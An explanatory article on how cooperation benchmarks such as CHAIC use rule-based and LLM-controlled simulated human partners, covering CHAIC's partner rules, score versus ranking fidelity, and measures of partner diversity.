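# Rule-based and LLM-controlled simulated human partners in cooperation benchmarks

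## What a simulated partner is and why benchmarks use one

A simulated partner is a program that plays the human in a test of how well an AI system cooperates with people. Researchers use simulated partners instead of human volunteers to test, and often to train, household robots, video-game teammates and software assistants.

*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such test, CHAIC, in which a robot helps a person with a physical limitation collect objects. In one task the person uses a wheelchair, and obstacles stand between most of the rooms. A program with hand-written rules takes the place of a real wheelchair user. It steers the wheelchair, searches for the target objects and carries them to a goal location. The robot, called the helper, is the agent being tested. It starts without knowing which objects its partner wants or what its partner cannot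 do, and has to work out both by watching. The score is the share of target objects that reach the goal in time, whichever of the two carried them. Working alone, the simulated wheelchair user delivers 7%. A helper that picks its plans at random raises that to 21%, and better helpers raise it to 40–44%.

### A score that belongs to a pair

Those percentages all include whatever the partner carried, and the robot's own contribution depends on what the partner does and where the partner gets stuck. The random helper tripled the score in the task with added obstacles but did not raise it in another CHAIC task with the same kind of wheelchair user and no added obstacles (50% with the helper, 51% without).

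A policy is the rule, program or model that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. A list of if-then rules, a neural network and a person's way of playing are all policies. A person's habit of adapting to a partner is part of their policy, because the adaptation depends on what they have observed. If π is the tested agent's policy and ρ the partner's, the score is J(π, ρ), the average reward that the two collect together over many runs. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) arranges such scores in a matrix, with a policy for each row and column and a score for each pairing. A benchmark result is one cell of that matrix, or an average over a few cells in the same row.

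The same robot can score very differently with different partners. In *Habitat 3.0*, a simulator of homes with robots and human figures, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) trained a robot to tidy up two objects alongside one simulated person. With that partner, the pair succeeded 98.5% of the time in houses the robot had never seen. When the same robot worked with a pool of ten partners, about two thirds of them new to it, the success rate fell to 50.9%.

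Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why cooperation is so sensitive to the other player's behaviour when competition is not. They use two example games in which an AI assumes that the other player will make no mistakes. In the competitive game, the AI expects 3 points but gets 7 because the human blunders. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points and heads for the branch where 8 is available, but the human takes the wrong turn and both players end up with 1, the worst outcome in the game. A partner's mistake hurts both players, and it does the most harm when the agent's plan depends on the partner making none.

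*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example of the same point. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they score 1 point if they choose the same one. An agent trained by playing with copies of itself (self-play) settles on some lever and scores 1.0 with its copy. A stranger trained the same way has probably settled on a different lever, so the expected score between strangers is 0.1. If matching on one of the levers is worth only 0.9, two sensible strangers should both pull that lever, because it is the only one that stands out. They would then score 0.9, compared with an average of 0.11 if they guessed among the other nine. Self-play never finds this solution, because an agent can score 1.0 with its copy by settling on any of the other levers.

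The policy that scores highest with a given partner is the *best response* to that partner:

$$BR(\rho) = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \rho)$$

The best response to a partner that always pulls lever seven is to pull lever seven, which is useless with a partner who prefers lever two. The best response also shows the highest score possible with a given partner. A helper that reaches 40% has done well if the maximum with that partner is 45%, and badly if it is 90%. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for cooperation tests, therefore measures both an agent's score and how close the agent comes to the best response for each partner.

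*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating well with a partner never met in training. Hu and colleagues introduced the term in a narrower sense, where several designers separately build agents to work with strangers, and the agents then meet with no time to learn about each other. Wang and colleagues apply it to any unseen partner, including people, which is the sense that matters for tests of cooperation with humans. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed an older, overlapping problem of joining unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement. Work on that problem usually lets the agent learn its teammates' habits while working with them.

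### Two averages

What a developer would like to know is how the agent will do with the people who end up using it. Call that population H, with each kind of person weighted by how often the agent will meet them:

$$J_{\text{people}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim H}\,[\,J(\pi, h)\,]$$

What a benchmark with n simulated partners p₁, …, pₙ reports is

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, p_i)$$

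Wang and colleagues define the target in much the same way, as an average over "deployment-time partners", but simplify by treating all of them as equally likely. The average over simulated partners matches the target if the simulated partners play as people do and occur in the right proportions. The two can also match by chance when errors with different partners cancel out, but this can't happen in a CHAIC task, which has only one simulated partner (n = 1).

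Even a correct average can hide how much a robot's results vary between partners. In Habitat 3.0, Puig and colleagues compared robots by how much faster the pair worked than the simulated person working alone. Across ten partners, the robot trained with a single partner made the work about 6% faster on average, slightly more than robots trained with several scripted partners. But it sped some partners up a great deal and slowed others down, while the robots with more varied training helped most partners a little. Someone living with one of these robots will care more about how much it helps them than about its average across partners.

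### Why not use people?

Small tests with people are quite affordable. For *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues recruited 114 people online to play Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players fill pots and deliver soup. Sessions lasted 31 minutes on average and paid $4 plus an average bonus of $6.74, or around $1,200 in total. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) compared three agents with 119 participants, who were each paid $7 to $10. Each participant played three four-minute rounds, for a total of about 24 hours of play.

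Training an agent with human partners would be impractically slow and expensive. Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps of the cooking game, and in their human study 300 steps took one minute. At that speed, a person would have to play for more than six years without a break to train one agent, which would cost over $1.1 million at the study's average rate of pay. Training with simulated partners took between three and eight days. Simulation is also fast in more complex environments. Habitat 3.0, which has three-dimensional houses and animated bodies, runs at about 1,190 frames per second on one graphics processor by simulating 16 homes at once.

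Testing on large benchmarks also requires more runs than human partners can practically do. Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 household tasks for *PARTNR*, a benchmark for robots that work alongside a person. They use simulated partners for the automated runs and real people as a check.

Repeatability would be a reason to use simulated partners even if volunteers were free. People learn during a session, get tired and differ from one another, which is why Strouse and colleagues shuffled the order of agents and kitchens for every participant. A laboratory comparing a new agent with last year's can rerun the same partner program, but it can't bring back last year's volunteers in the same condition. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives both repeatability and cost as reasons to simulate the users of AI assistants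 that write code and documents. Safety is another reason when the agent is a physical robot. Puig and colleagues list it first among the obstacles to testing with real people, and a robot that learns by trial and error should not practise near people it could hurt, such as someone in a wheelchair.

Some simulated partners are expensive to build, though. Wang and colleagues rate the cost of hand-written specialist partners as high, the same as for human players, because an expert has to design the rules and most of that work does not carry over to a new task. Once built, these partners can be run repeatedly at almost no extra cost.

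Many researchers therefore test agents with both simulated partners and people. Strouse and colleagues used simulated partners, which they call a "cheap proxy" for people, to decide which agents to test in a human study. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports one set of tests with a model of human play and another with live participants.

### Three kinds of controller

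A *scripted partner* follows hand-written rules or a hand-designed planner. Examples include CHAIC's wheelchair user and several partners in Habitat 3.0, where a planner directs the simulated person to fetch one, both or neither of two objects.

A *learned partner* gets its policy from recorded human play or from practice. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five Overcooked kitchens and trained networks to predict a player's next action, which is called behaviour cloning. They reserved half of the data for a separate "proxy human" that they used only as a test partner. Other designers use reinforcement learning, in which the partner learns to play by trial and error, guided by rewards, without human data.

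An *LLM-controlled partner* uses a prompted large language model to make its decisions and often to write its messages. In *CollabBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 plays the teammates. At each turn, it receives the current observation and a profile describing the player it should imitate. Du and colleagues had suggested LLM control in 2024 as a possible remedy for the lack of diversity in their rule-based partners.

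### What counts as a good stand-in

A simulated partner can be an adequate substitute for people in two senses. *Score fidelity* is how closely a tested agent's score with simulated partners matches its score with people. *Ranking fidelity is* whether simulated partners put several tested agents in the same order as people do. Ranking fidelity is enough for choosing between three robots, but deciding whether any of them is fit for a hospital ward requires score fidelity.

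The two can differ. In this example, three robot helpers, A, B and C, work with people, then with clumsy simulated partners that keep dropping things, then with obliging ones that always step out of the robot's way. The figures are invented and give the percentage of tasks completed.

| Helper | With people | With clumsy partners | With obliging partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 56 |
| B | 57 | 25 | 57 |
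| C | 54 | 20 | 58 |

With the clumsy partners, the agents rank in the same order as they do with people, but their scores are off by 32 points on average. With the obliging partners, the scores are off by less than 3 points on average, but the ranking is reversed. Perhaps A did better with people because it was better at making way at the right time, which doesn't help when the partner always makes way first.

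Accurate simulated scores prevent large ranking errors, although a perfect ranking puts no bound on the error in the scores. If every simulated score is within e points of the score with people, two agents can change places only when their real scores differ by less than 2e. Here e is 4, so agents A and C, which are 6 points apart, could change places, but agents 10 points apart could not.

Researchers have measures for both. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which studies simulated users of software agents, groups tasks by difficulty and averages the gap between success rates with people and with simulated users across the groups; zero is a perfect match. For rankings, the common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, as with the obliging partners above. It treats every swap alike, however little the agents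 differ. Robotics researchers have the same problem when they compare simulated with physical trials, and *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposes weighting each swap by the real difference between the two agents. The measure takes the worst swap involving each agent and averages these values over all the agents. For the obliging partners, the values are 6, 3 and 6, which average 5 points. This describes the harm fairly, because although the order is reversed, a buyer who trusted it would lose only 6 points by choosing C instead of A.

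Agents' scores seem to be more fragile than their rankings, at least when one simulator replaces another. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of AI agents that serve simulated customers, switching the model behind the customer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.4 cut the average task reward from 0.32 to 0.21, while a larger run with 25 agents preserved their ranking. Both customers were language models, so the result doesn't show whether human customers would produce either ranking.

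Simulated partners also don't need to act like people for a benchmark to rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues compared six simulators against 351 real working sessions, and the simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the real users.

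## How a scripted partner decides what to do

Every simulated partner in CHAIC, including the wheelchair user, follows one set of rules, which Du and colleagues describe in a single paragraph. They call the partner the "constrained agent" because most versions of it have a physical limitation. The rules select a plan, such as exploring or picking up a particular basket, and lower-level code turns the plan into individual movements. Whether the partner succeeds in carrying out the plan depends on its simulated body.

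### Four bodies and eight tasks

Each body has a reaching range and a strength limit. The child is 1.2 metres tall and can reach up to 1.5 metres. The wheelchair user can reach objects between 0.25 and 1.5 metres from the floor and can't get past obstacles such as a couch. The frail person has a strength of 100, compared with the helper's 600. The person with a bicycle walks slowly, has to park the bicycle before picking anything up, and is accompanied by a small child who sometimes runs away.

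Du and colleagues built eight tasks around these bodies, including one with an unimpaired partner for comparison.

| Task | Partner | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Unimpaired adult | Nothing added |
| Low target | Wheelchair user | Target objects are on the ground |
| Obstacle | Wheelchair user | Obstacles stand between most rooms |
| High target | Child | Target objects are high up, and fragile ones may break |
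| High goal location | Child | The delivery point is high up |
| High container | Child | The containers are high up |
| Shopping | Person with a bicycle | The partner's child runs away |
| Moving house | Frail person | Much of the furniture is too heavy for the partner |

The indoor tasks take place in six to eight connected rooms, with about ten target objects and up to six containers. The shopping task has six shops along a street and 11 to 13 targets. In the moving-house task, the two agents load five pieces of furniture onto a truck about ten metres away. The furniture weighs between 50 and 900, measured in the same units as strength. The heaviest pieces exceed even the helper's limit, but the two agents can lift a piece together.

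### What the helper has to work out

The agents can't speak, so the helper can't ask what its partner wants or has trouble with. They can only move forward, turn, pick things up, put them down and wait. The helper has to learn about its partner by watching it through a camera, which requires keeping it in view. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the helper received a complete record of the partner's actions. Du and colleagues removed the record after conference reviewers objected that no real helper would have one.

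The simulator gives the partner the correct label for every object in view, so that recognition errors don't affect its performance. The helper, however, has to recognise objects from raw images.

Indoors and in the shops, the target objects are objects of one kind, such as fruit, plus one object of a different kind. The high-target task adds two fragile vases. A helper that sees its partner take an apple can guess that the partner wants the grapes too, but it can identify the odd one out only by seeing the partner pick it up. In the shopping task, the prompt for one of the language-model helpers includes advice to collect the same kind of things as the partner. Real shoppers are harder to predict, since someone who has just picked up apples may need batteries next.

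The partner's limits show mainly in its failed actions. In *Human-AI Cooperation*, the slides for their conference poster, Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a girl who tries to pick up an orange but can't reach it. A good helper should conclude that she wants the orange and that it is too high for her, and fetch it. To make this possible, the researchers trained a video model to sort clips of the partner's actions into six classes, including successful and failed pick-ups. The model classifies 86% of clips correctly when tested on clips held back from training. It seems to do worse during the tasks, where the partner is often far away or partly out of sight.

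### The rules, frame by frame

An episode lasts at most 3,000 frames, the simulator's unit of time. Du and colleagues state the partner's deadlines as percentages of the episode. In frames, the rules are:

1. Explore to find target objects, containers and the goal location.
2. Pick up targets and containers whenever a hand is free. While more than 1,500 frames remain and the partner has no container, a container has priority. Otherwise a target does.
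3. If several targets are available, go to the nearest.
4. Whenever an object in hand can go into a container, put it in.
5. When there is no room to carry more, take everything to the goal location.
6. Once fewer than 750 frames remain, take any target in hand to the goal location immediately. If the partner has not yet found the goal location, this rule applies once fewer than 1,125 frames remain.

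The moving-house task lasts only 1,500 frames, which halves all of these thresholds.

Prioritizing containers makes sense early in an episode. The partner can carry two objects in its hands, or four if one hand holds a container with three objects, so containers cut the trips needed for ten targets from five to three. But a container disappears once it reaches the goal, so each trip needs a new one, and late in the episode the detour to get one may not save time. The partner has a deadline for deliveries because the goal is often a long walk away.

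Suppose that at frame 600 the wheelchair user has empty hands, an apple is two metres away and a basket is eight metres away. With 2,400 frames left, it goes to the basket first. By frame 1,400 it has three pieces of fruit in the basket and a fourth in its other hand, so it heads for the goal and arrives at frame 1,700. From then on, with 1,300 frames or fewer left, it would choose the apple over the basket. At frame 2,260 it is holding an orange, and another is one metre away. Because only 740 frames remain, the deadline rule applies, and the partner delivers the first orange without picking up the second, which most people would also take. It can come back for more, but the rule applies again each time it picks something up, so it carries one object per trip for the rest of the episode.

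If the wheelchair user has not found the goal, the change comes at frame 1,875. From then on, whenever it is holding a target, it tries to go to the goal it has not yet found, which presumably means it explores without collecting anything else.

The published list of rules can't be the whole program, because it has no rule for parking a bicycle or lifting a sofa with the helper. It also doesn't cover waiting while the helper clears an obstacle, which Du and colleagues show the wheelchair user doing on the project's website. The choices it does cover all depend on the time left, the partner's hands and what the partner has found, not on what the helper is doing or which body the partner has. This is one reason scripted partners behave so much alike.

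### Attempts beyond the body's limits

Because the rules ignore the body, the child will head for the nearest target even if it is on top of a refrigerator. The simulator doesn't rule out such an attempt. It decides the outcome by chance, with a probability of success of

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\exp(-\delta/\alpha)}{\beta}$$

where δ is the amount by which the action exceeds the limit, and α and β are constants. Du and colleagues give no values for the constants, and in their slides Du and colleagues add that the probabilities differ between the bodies. The following figures use invented values, α = 0.3 metres and β = 1.25, to show how the formula works for the child, who can reach 1.5 metres.

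If an apple is at 1.8 metres, δ is 0.3 metres and the chance of success is exp(−1)/1.25, or about 29%. At 1.6 metres it is 57%, and at 2.1 metres it is 11%. The constant α determines how quickly the chance falls with height. Here, every extra 0.3 metres divides it by about 2.7. The constant β creates a sudden drop at the 1.5-metre limit. An object at that height is within reach, so the formula doesn't apply, but the chance for an object slightly higher is at most 1/β, here 80%.

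When an action exceeds two limits, the simulator multiplies the two probabilities of success. If the object at 1.8 metres is also too heavy for the child, and its weight alone would reduce the chance of success to 50%, the combined chance is about 15%.

The partner may well repeat a failed attempt, because none of the listed rules makes it give up on an object and the same object is usually still the nearest target. If each attempt is independent, then with the invented constants it would need an average of three or four attempts at 1.8 metres and about nine at 2.1 metres. In one log from the shopping task, a helper took about 65 frames between picking up a piece of fruit and putting it into its basket. At that pace, nine attempts would take nearly 600 frames, a fifth of the episode, to get one object off a high shelf. A helper that recognises the problem after the first or second failure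 can save most of that time.

The scores without a helper give some idea of how much each limitation matters. The unimpaired partner delivers 53% of the targets alone. The wheelchair user delivers 51% when the targets are on the ground, so its difficulty with low objects seems to lower its score very little, although the two tasks use different episodes. A helper can therefore score well in the low-target task without noticing its partner's limitation. The child delivers only 30% when the targets are high up.

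### Scores from mid-2024

Du and colleagues ran their main experiments between 28 May and 5 June 2024, so the language-model helpers' scores reflect the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o available then. Much stronger models have appeared since.

Two of the helpers in the table below use language models. The GPT-4o helper receives a text description of the situation and the last ten images from its camera. The GPT-4 helper receives only text, including the video model's reports of what the partner did, which Du and colleagues call behaviour modelling. Both language models choose their next plan from a list. Only the oracle helper has the true list of targets, correct labels for all objects and the progress of the task. The figures are the percentage of targets that the two agents delivered between them.

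| Task | No helper | Random | Rule-based | GPT-4o | GPT-4 with behaviour modelling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 53 | 52 | 64 | 63 | 65 | 77 |
| Low target | 51 | 50 | 66 | 69 | 70 | 82 |
| Obstacle | 7 | 21 | 44 | 40 | 42 | 60 |
| High target | 30 | 27 | 35 | 33 | 38 | 49 |
| High goal location | 28 | 33 | 35 | 26 | 36 | 61 |
| High container | 37 | 36 | 45 | 43 | 49 | 69 |
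| Shopping | 37 | 39 | 49 | 50 | 58 | 61 |
| Moving house | 17 | 48 | 65 | 70 | 69 | 76 |

Excluding the oracle, the GPT-4 helper scores highest in six of the eight tasks, and Du and colleagues call it a strong baseline. But each score is an average over only 12 test episodes, with a standard error of 2 to 5 percentage points. (The standard error is how much the average would typically vary if the researchers drew another 12 episodes.) In the task with no constraint, the GPT-4 helper leads the rule-based helper by 1 point, and the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points if the two errors are independent. The gap between these two helpers is smaller than its standard error in every task except shopping, where the GPT-4 helper leads by 9 points, or 2.5 standard errors. That is fairly good evidence of a real difference, though weaker than if shopping were the only task, because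 it has the largest of the eight gaps.

The GPT-4 helper leads by an average of 3 points across all the tasks, with a standard error of about 1.8. It may well be the better helper, but the experiment is too small to establish this. Comparing the helpers episode by episode might be more precise, because some episodes are probably harder for every helper, but the paper reports only averages. The larger differences are more certain. The rule-based helper clearly beats the random one in most tasks, and the oracle beats the rule-based helper by at least 11 points in every task.

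Similar scores can also come from different behaviour. In the obstacle task, the rule-based helper scores 44% and the GPT-4 helper 42%, but the rule-based helper carried only 19% of the delivered objects, compared with 45% for the GPT-4 helper. The wheelchair user did most of the carrying with the rule-based helper, presumably because it could move between rooms once the helper had cleared the way. Even the random helper, which tripled the score, carried only 9% of the objects. Du and colleagues observed that the language-model helpers often carried objects alone when they should have removed the obstacles first. The GPT-4 helper's share is consistent with that explanation, but the GPT-4o helper's share of 17% is not.

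In some tasks, the GPT-4o helper instead failed to work out which objects its partner wanted, kept following the partner around, and sometimes blocked its path. Du and colleagues say this is why it occasionally did worse than no helper, as in the task with a high goal location. Both language models were worse than the simple rules at keeping the shopping task's runaway child with its parent. The child was away for 38% of the time with the GPT-4 helper and 39% with GPT-4o, compared with 30% with the rule-based helper.

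The moving-house task tests the helper's strength more than its understanding of its partner. All the furniture has to go onto the truck, so the helper doesn't need to infer which pieces its partner wants, and the helper is six times as strong as its partner. A random helper raises the score from 17% to 48%.

Du and colleagues also trained two helpers by reinforcement learning, but these helped much only in the moving-house task. The simpler one scored below the no-helper level in six of the eight tasks. These results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because each helper trained for only 10,000 steps per task, whereas Strouse and colleagues trained their Overcooked agents for a billion. The simulator was so slow that 10,000 steps took a day.

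### Helpers that share the partner's rules

The rule-based helper runs almost the same program as the partner, with the same priority for containers and the same deadlines. The only difference Du and colleagues name is that the helper doesn't know what its partner wants, so it picks its targets at random from all the available objects. They also describe it as choosing the nearest object, and don't explain how the two rules combine. The oracle helper behaves the same way as the rule-based helper but knows what the partner wants.

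This makes the rule-based scores hard to interpret. Sharing the partner's rules could help, because both agents would start delivering at the same time and neither would have to wait for the other. It could also hurt if both go for the same basket. Du and colleagues didn't test a rule-based helper with different rules or pair the same helper with a partner that follows different rules, so their results can't separate the quality of the helper's rules from how well they fit this partner.

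The oracle is also a weaker benchmark than its name suggests. Du and colleagues describe its score as close to the upper bound for a helper. It has perfect information, but it is not the best response to the partner, because its general-purpose rules don't use the partner's predictable habits. A helper written for this partner could, for example, bring it a container, knowing that it will look for one throughout the first half of the episode. In the shopping task, the GPT-4 helper came within 3 points of the oracle without being given the list of targets, which suggests better planning could raise the maximum there.

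Human experts wrote the partner's rules, and Du and colleagues report no recordings of wheelchair users, frail people or children, and no trials with them. They state in the dataset's documentation that the data do not relate to people, because the dataset contains only humanoid agents. CHAIC's score fidelity and ranking fidelity are therefore unknown. A real wheelchair user would probably already know which shelves are out of reach, and would ask for help or plan around them before failing several times. A helper that learns about its partner mainly by watching failed attempts might then have much less evidence to learn from.

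### The limitation and the proposed remedy

Du and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their conclusion. They write that some aspects of human behaviour are hard to simulate, particularly how physical limitations appear. They add that rule-based control makes the partners' behaviour "lack diversity", a problem that "may be solved by leveraging LLMs to control constrained agents".

Du and colleagues don't measure diversity or test an LLM-controlled partner, so the second sentence is a suggestion for future work. The test would have been fairly easy, because their GPT-4 helper already chooses its next plan from a list, as the partner's rules do, and a language model could replace those rules without changes to the body or the simulator. However, their language-model helpers often went to a distant object when an identical one was nearby, and underestimated how long it would take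 to reach the goal. A partner controlled by the same models might have behaved in more varied ways than the scripted one partly because it made such mistakes, which aren't necessarily the ones people make. They don't discuss this possibility, and their one warning about language models, that the models may generate malicious content, concerns the helpers.

CHAIC doesn't seem to have changed. The June 2025 revision of the paper keeps the rule-based partner and repeats the two sentences, and Du and colleagues mention no LLM-controlled version on the project's website. *Virtual Community* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the nearest follow-up from the same laboratory, simulates a town in which language models write a character and a daily schedule for each resident. The residents follow these schedules, so the models choose what they do before the day begins, not in response to a helper.

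Other groups have replaced the rules in different ways. *Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained test partners on recordings of 36 people moving objects together in a physics simulation. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the proposal. In its simulated homes, a language model with a personality profile decides every hour what the human partner wants to do next.

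## Why scripted partners behave so much alike

A cooperation test can vary in its rooms, its target objects, whether the partner's actions succeed, and what the partner chooses to do. Runs of the same CHAIC task vary widely in all of these except the partner's choices. For example, a child who gets an apple off a high shelf at the first attempt in one run may need five attempts in the next, but the partner makes its decisions in the same way in both.

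| Source of variation | Example | What CHAIC provides |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and task | Where the rooms and objects are | Eight tasks, each with 12 test episodes |
| The partner's body | How high the partner can reach | Four bodies with limitations and one without |
| Random noise | Whether an attempt beyond the body's limits succeeds | A success rate for each such attempt |
| Choice | Whether to finish one room before starting the next | One list of rules |

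Behavioural diversity means that different partners make different choices in the same situation. CHAIC's rules do not depend on the partner's body, so the child and the wheelchair user would choose the same plan in the same situation. The helper affects the partner's choices only by changing the situation. If the helper takes the nearest apple, the partner heads for the next one, just as it would if the first apple had never been there.

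*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of such differences called expected action variation, which is roughly the chance that two agents drawn at random from a population choose different actions in the same state. The value is 0 if all the agents always act alike and 1 if no two ever do. Each CHAIC task has a single partner policy, so the value for each task would be 0 unless the partner's program makes some choices at random.

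McKee and colleagues also tested whether varied layouts and varied partners have separate effects. They trained agents in four games and kept the layouts the same when they changed the number of partners. Training on more layouts improved performance on unseen layouts in all four games, but training with more varied partners helped in only some of them.

CHAIC's helper has to work out its partner's targets and physical limits, and Du and colleagues found that this is hard. In the indoor tasks, only 25–47% of the objects that the GPT-4 helper delivered were ones its partner wanted. But a helper that knows these targets and limits has nothing more to learn about a particular wheelchair user, because all the wheelchair users in CHAIC have the same habits.

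### What one list of rules leaves out

Real people have preferences that the score doesn't reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an Overcooked kitchen that accepts both onion soup and tomato soup. The tomatoes are far away, so onion soup is more efficient, but someone who dislikes onions may make tomato soup anyway. When Yu and colleagues used Strouse and colleagues' method to create a pool of practice partners for this kitchen, every partner learned to cook only onion soup. The agent that trained with them then put onions into pots that its partner was filling with tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. CHAIC's partner has no such preferences. It always goes to the nearest target, whereas a person might clear one room at a time or carry the vases first because they are fragile.

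People also make mistakes and change their minds. CHAIC's partner often fails, but its failures are physical. No listed rule makes it forget where it saw a basket, or makes it put down an orange because it has thought of a better plan. It can't ask for help, turn down an offer or explain its actions, because agents in CHAIC can't talk.

Perhaps the most important thing scripted partners leave out is that people adapt to the helper. Li and colleagues tested five agents with 130 people in Overcooked. One agent, trained with maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), always walked counter-clockwise around a small ring-shaped kitchen. People adjusted by choosing the opposite direction, and they scored slightly more with this agent than with Li and colleagues' own, which varied its route and got into more conflicts with them. When the partner was a network trained to imitate human play,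 Li and colleagues' agent had scored higher than the MEP agent in the same kitchen. This explanation comes from recorded games, not a controlled test, but it is plausible. It also suggests that people can adapt quickly, since each game lasted only a minute. A scripted partner with no rule for learning treats a helper the same way in their hundredth episode as in their first.

### Why noise doesn't supply diversity

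Adding randomness is an easy way to make a script less uniform. For example, the partner might pick a random target one time in ten. This makes the partner harder to predict, but it gives the helper no more reason to learn about its partner. Information theory has separate measures for how unpredictable a partner's actions are and how much those actions reveal about the partner.

Let S be the situation, which covers what is around the partner, what it is holding and how much time is left. Let A be the partner's next action, and let Z be the partner's identity, meaning which of the possible partners the helper is working with. The entropy H(A|S) measures how uncertain the next action is to someone who knows the situation but not the partner:

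$$H(A|S) = -\sum_s p(s) \sum_a p(a|s)\,\log_2 p(a|s)$$

Here p(s) is how often situation s occurs and p(a|s) is how often action a follows it. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The total splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(A|S) = H(A|S,Z) + I(Z;A|S)$$

H(A|S,Z) is the uncertainty about the partner's action that remains when both S and the partner's identity are known, so it measures noise. I(Z;A|S), the mutual information between identity and action given S, is the uncertainty removed by learning the partner's identity, so it measures behavioural diversity.

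Suppose a wheelchair user comes to ten forks in a corridor, and at each one a helper has to run ahead and open the door the user will take, left or right. If the only possible partner tosses a coin at every fork, each turn is uncertain by one bit, and seeing earlier turns doesn't help predict the next. Now suppose there are two equally common partners, one who always goes left and one who always goes right. If the helper doesn't know which partner it has, the first turn is still uncertain by one bit, but seeing it removes all uncertainty about the rest. The table adds a mixed case and shows how many doors a helper would get right on average if it remembered every turn and guessed as well as possible.

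| Possible partners | Total (bits) | Noise (bits) | Diversity (bits) | Correct doors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One who tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Two who always choose oppositely | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Two who prefer opposite sides and take their own side 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 8.4 |

All three cases are equally unpredictable at the first fork, but a helper benefits from learning who its partner is only when partners differ from each other.

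The diversity part is at most log₂ n bits, where n is the number of possible partners. With one partner it is therefore zero, however much noise the script contains. Two scripts can supply at most one bit, and eight scripts at most three. CHAIC has some diversity if the partner's targets and body are part of the identity Z, because partners with different targets do different things, but it has none if they are part of the situation S.

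*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MEP method, which trains a pool of practice partners and rewards them for the entropy of the pool's average policy. This entropy is the total uncertainty about the next action in a given situation when all the partners are equally likely to be the one acting. Zhao and colleagues wanted partners that explore and differ from one another, but the reward doesn't distinguish between the two, so maximising it can produce a lot of random behaviour.

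In one of Zhao and colleagues' kitchens, the entropy of the average policy, measured with natural logarithms, was 0.99 without the reward and 1.79 when the reward had a large weight. Players have six possible actions, so the maximum is ln 6, also 1.79. With the large weight, the average policy was therefore choosing almost evenly among all six. Five perfectly predictable partners could reach at most ln 5, or 1.61, so if this pool had five partners, like the one in their video, some of the entropy must have come from randomness in individual partners' choices. They describe one partner in the video as throwing an onion "into a random spot".

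### Differences that call for different help

Even the diversity part of the entropy counts differences that don't matter to a helper. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call two partners superficially different if the same best response works for both. In their example, two players earn a reward by meeting at either of two landmarks, A and B. A pool of partners who all reach A by different routes looks varied, but the helper only has to walk to A. If some partners go to A and others to B, the helper has to watch its partner and follow, even if their routes are otherwise alike. A helper trained only with partners who go to A will go there regardless, and earn little with a partner who goes to B.

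By this standard, the physical differences between CHAIC's partners are a useful kind of diversity, because the wheelchair user needs someone to clear obstacles and the child needs someone to fetch things from high places. But CHAIC lacks two wheelchair users who need different help, such as one who wants a clear path and one who would rather wait near the goal while the helper does the carrying.

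Partners can need different help only if the task allows it. Wang and colleagues found that good and bad agents performed almost equally well in two commonly used Overcooked kitchens where players share few resources. Even an agent trained by self-play did well there. The differences grew when kitchens forced players to interact more often or when there were more recipes. This may partly explain why varied partners helped in only some of McKee and colleagues' games. In CHAIC's moving-house task, much the same help would suit almost any partner.

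Wang and colleagues turn the idea into a number, *best-response diversity* (BR-Div). For each partner pᵢ, they train an approximate best response. They then count how often certain events, such as picking up an onion, occur when the best response plays with that partner. The average counts form a list of numbers, θᵢ. Multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the similarity of two best responses, and BR-Div is the determinant of the table of similarities:

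$$\text{BR-Div}(\{p_1,\dots,p_M\}) = \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$$

With two partners and two kinds of event, fetching high objects and clearing obstacles, each partner's list has two numbers and is scaled to length 1. If both partners need only fetching, both lists are (1, 0), every entry of K is 1, and the determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. If one needs only fetching and the other only clearing, the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the determinant is 1. If one needs only fetching and the other needs some of each, with lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the determinant is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

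Wang and colleagues choose test partners by generating a large pool and searching it for the subset with the highest BR-Div. When they instead chose the partners whose own behaviour was most varied, the best responses varied less. But BR-Div depends heavily on which events the designer counts. If two best responses differ only in ways the designer doesn't count, the determinant is zero. It is also zero for any set with more partners than kinds of event.

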